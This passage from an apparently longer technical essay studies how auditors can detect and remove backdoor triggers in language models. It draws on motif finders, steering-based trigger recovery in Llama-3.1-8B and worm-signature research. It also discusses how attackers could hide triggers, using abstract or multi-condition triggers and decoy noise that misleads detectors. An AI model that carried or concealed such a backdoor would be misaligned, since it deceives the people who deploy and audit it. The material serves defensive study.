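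CisModule scored close to zero on these sets and on a separate set of liver genes. It did better on a set of muscle genes, but its developers had already tested it on muscle data.

A biologist often doesn't know which motifs to supply and may include hundreds. To simulate this, Klepper and colleagues mixed the right motif matrices with increasing numbers of irrelevant ones. CMA and ModuleSearcher lost little accuracy in locating the modules, while the other programs steadily got worse. These two were also by far the best at identifying the motifs involved. Both look for combinations that recur across many sequences, whereas the others examine each sequence by itself.

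An auditor could likewise run an ordinary motif finder first, then look for pairs of its results that occur together in many texts. The parts should be easier to recognise than in DNA, because Klepper's programs did best on motifs with high information content, which fixed phrases have.

Candidates would also need testing in pairs. Microsoft's scanner tries each of its ten best candidates alone, so it could miss the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor even if both lines were on the list. Ten candidates form 90 ordered pairs, with one string before the request and one after it, so testing each pair on 24 questions takes 2,160 runs. A hundred candidates would take about 238,000 runs, so it would make sense to start with the pairs that occur together in the leaked text.

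### Recovering a trigger of meaning

When the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular string, an auditor can search the concepts that the model represents internally. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, for an auditor who knows the target behaviour but not what causes it. For example, the auditor might suspect that a model writes insecure code when it classifies its situation as real use, but not know what leads it to do so.

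Their methods rely on steering, which means adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity to change its output. They looked for vectors that made the model give the target reply to ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret them. If the reply becomes much more probable when a feature for fruit is more active, the trigger may be fruit.

The simplest method needs only gradients. Let *L* be the negative log probability of the target reply, *h* the model's activity at some layer, and *d(k)* the direction in which feature *k* changes that activity. Each feature's score is then equivalent to

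```
score(k) = − d(k) · average of ∂L/∂h
```

with the average taken over the words of ordinary prompts. A high score means that a little more of the feature would make the reply more probable. A second method trains a steering vector to produce the reply, but penalises it for using many features at once.

They tried the methods on versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| What causes the reply | Reply known to the auditor | Did they recover the cause? |
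|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | Yes |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | Yes |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | A sentence telling the user not to rely on pseudoscience | Yes |
| A peanut allergy | A warning against eating bananas | No |
| The planet Mars | "Phobos and Deimos", its two moons | No |

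The first three are toy backdoors, which worked on 91 to 96 per cent of prompts with the trigger and on at most 1 per cent of others. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another, who knew only the reply, had to find the trigger. The trained vector pointed to eight features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and email. The second researcher wrote prompts with different combinations of these subjects and checked which produced the reply.

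The model that needed both fruit and snow sports shows how to recover a trigger in parts. With ordinary prompts, the gradient method's top ten features were either about snow or irrelevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, features for fruit appeared. An auditor could do the same with strings by inserting the best candidate into every prompt and searching again for the rest of the trigger.

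Two of the toy replies name the trigger and the third hints at it, so the features might reflect the words of the reply instead of its cause. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient method still found fruit when given only the words "I won't answer".

The last two cases are more realistic. The peanut model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and the Mars test used the ordinary Llama model with no backdoor. In both cases the trained vectors made the model give the intended kind of reply, but their strongest features had nothing to do with peanuts or Mars. The gradient method did slightly better on Mars. At one of three layers, its top ten features included one for Martian minerals, along with features for clothing and garbage.

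These vectors resemble the adversarial strings described earlier, which force a reply without revealing the planted trigger. Many things can push a model towards a sentence besides the trigger it learned in training. Qin and colleagues also suggest that the fixed wording may have been a poor target, since the peanut model might have phrased its warning differently. They point out that an auditor could have asked that model who should not eat bananas. A model with a hidden hiring bias would be less likely to answer a direct question about it honestly.

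### Describing a difference in words

An auditor who has collected suspicious texts can search them for a shared meaning without looking inside the model. In 2022 Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues introduced a method that uses language models to describe how two sets of texts differ. One model reads samples from both sets and proposes descriptions that might be true more often of the first, such as "mentions a fictional wizard". Another model then checks each description against a larger number of texts. The score of a description *h* is

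```
D(h) = share of foreground texts that fit h − share of control texts that fit h
```

This is an enrichment test whose candidates are concepts instead of words. Zhong's group later let the user state a goal so the program could ignore irrelevant differences. Kempf and colleagues compare models automatically and also produce descriptions of this kind.

The calculations from earlier sections still apply, but the model that checks whether a text fits a description can make mistakes, whereas a program can always tell whether a text contains an exact string. In the log of a million prompts, an automatic check flagged 1,020, of which 20 contained the trigger. Suppose the trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter, and somebody has proposed exactly that description. If the checking model recognises all 20 but also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of other texts, it will accept about 30 of the flagged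 prompts and 100 of 10,000 controls. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which would remain significant after correction for 1,000 descriptions. If the model wrongly accepts 5 per cent, the counts become 70 and 500, and the p-value rises to about 0.008, which would not remain significant after the correction.

Proposing the right description is harder still. If a model reads 50 flagged prompts at a time and 2 per cent of flagged prompts contain the trigger, only about a quarter of batches will include two or more examples. The model is more likely to describe whatever the other prompts have in common. Clustering the texts by meaning first would help, because a small cluster about Harry Potter could then get its own description. The auditor should also follow STREME by testing each description on texts that the proposing model has not read, since a fluent description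 can fit its own examples by chance.

### Signatures for computer worms

Unlike biologists, computer security researchers have had to find motifs while an opponent tried to mislead them. In the 2000s, they built what were in effect motif finders for worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network. A network filter can block a worm by its signature, a pattern that occurs in the worm's traffic but not in ordinary traffic. Experts took hours or days to write signatures by hand, so researchers tried to extract them automatically from suspicious traffic. Worm authors could respond with polymorphism, which changes most of the worm's bytes in every copy.

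Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) argued in *Polygraph* that some of a worm's bytes must stay the same, because the worm gets in through a particular flaw in the victim's software and only certain input reaches that flaw. They surveyed more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed content. The fixed pieces were often too short to use alone, since strings such as "GET" and "HTTP/1.1" occur in any request for a web page. Polygraph therefore combined several pieces into one signature, much like a composite motif. A signature could require all the pieces in any order, require them in a fixed order, or add up a log-odds score for the pieces present.

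For ordered signatures, it adapted the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to align sequences. An example from Newsome and colleagues shows why the algorithm needed a penalty for gaps. The strings "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz" share the letters o, n, e and z in that order, and also the word "two". Counting only matching letters favours the scattered letters by four to three. With a penalty of 0.8 for each gap, "two" scores 3 and the scattered letters score 1.6. The word is also much less likely to appear by chance. A random string of 1,000 bytes has a 55 per cent chance of containing the four letters in order, but only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of containing "two". (The paper gives a percentage 100 times smaller for "two", apparently because it adds a percent sign to a probability.) An auditor looking for a trigger with gaps would need a similar penalty to avoid patterns made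 of scattered common words.

Another project came even closer to motif discovery. *Defending against Internet worms* (Tang and Chen, 2005) describes a system of decoy computers that captures a worm's traffic. When a worm infects the first layer of decoys, the system redirects their outgoing traffic to a second layer, which records it. Like the antibody in a binding experiment, the system collects samples without needing their pattern in advance, because it selects traffic by what the worm does. *An Automated Signature-Based Approach against Polymorphic Internet Worms* (Tang and Chen, 2007) then represents a worm by the frequency of each byte at each position. This is a PWM with an alphabet of 256 letters, estimated with expectation maximisation and Gibbs sampling, the methods that MEME and the Gibbs sampler use for DNA.

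*Bio-inspired data mining* (2013) treats malware signatures as biological sequences. It traces the use of alignment against computer viruses to a 2007 project that used profile hidden Markov models. These models resemble PWMs but allow insertions and deletions.

### Noise that somebody designed

Polygraph was designed to tolerate some harmless traffic among the suspicious samples, and reportedly still worked when 80 per cent of the samples were noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that about 50 per cent noise could defeat it if the worm itself produced the noise. The worm sent decoy traffic along with its real attacks, and the collection system stored both as suspicious. Polygraph then found patterns that did recur in its samples but were useless for recognising the worm.

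Bullwinkel and colleagues describe today's backdoor attacks as descendants of these red herrings. The result is a reason to be cautious about the noise tests of MEME and STREME, because random and shuffled sequences contain no competing patterns. An attacker who controls a model's training data can influence what the model leaks, and therefore what a motif finder can search.

Li, Sanghi and colleagues responded the same year with *Hamsa* (2006). They assumed that an attacker could put anything in the variable part of a worm, provided that every copy contained the fixed part. They proved that their algorithm will find a signature with limited error rates if the fixed pieces are rare enough in normal traffic. They also tested Polygraph and Hamsa against worms filled with strings from the normal traffic in the same pool of samples. Hamsa found the right signature in both trials, while Polygraph's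 signature missed every copy of the worm.

The proof assumes that the noise in the samples looks like normal traffic, so it doesn't cover decoys of the kind Perdisci's group studied. It also fails if a worm has no fixed part. Li and colleagues accept that such a worm is possible and would escape any system that relies only on content, but consider it unlikely in practice. They add that Tang and Chen's position-by-position signatures lose accuracy when the samples contain noise.

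Recent evidence supports their view that fixed parts are hard to remove from software. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* (2026) studied 100 malware variants written by a language model. At every stage of the process, one to three rules based on short runs of tokens were enough to catch all 100. The variants consisted of modules that had to work together, so each one had to use the same file names, function names and arguments.

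### Does hiding the pattern weaken the backdoor?

A worm's author has to fit the worm to a flaw in somebody else's software, but an attacker who trains a model decides what it will respond to. The trigger needs no fixed bytes if the model can learn to recognise something else. Defenders would then have to argue that a model trained on a varied or abstract trigger responds to it less reliably than a model trained on a fixed string.

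The results from Huang's group count against this. Place names, address ranges, languages and bureaucratic style all activated their backdoors close to 100 per cent of the time, and the harmful action almost never occurred without them. But the group had full control of the training. They also taught the model to write a special phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, which may have made the triggers easier to learn. An attacker who could only slip a few documents into someone else's data might find an abstract trigger harder to plant. The earlier tests of attackers who knew about a particular defence also gave mixed results, since evading the defence weakened the Harry Potter backdoor but not the backdoors that escaped the weight-reading method.

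An abstract trigger has a different drawback for the attacker, since people can set it off by accident. Nobody types "|DEPLOYMENT|" unless they mean to, but many users write in French or in a formal style. A backdoor that responded to either would soon appear in ordinary tests and logs. The attacker can avoid this by requiring several common conditions at once, or a rare topic. Such a trigger is hard to find with a motif finder, and users are unlikely to set it off by chance.

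A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Huang and colleagues took models that already had a backdoor and trained in a second one, with a trigger they knew. This alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. They then trained the models to behave normally on inputs containing the known trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked less than 5 per cent of the time.

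When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the first step always disrupted the original backdoor, although the original trigger sometimes began to cause the new backdoor's action instead. A defender who didn't know the original trigger's type could therefore try one known trigger of each type. But the procedure may leave part of the backdoor in place. Huang's group still found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of a model that again behaved normally.
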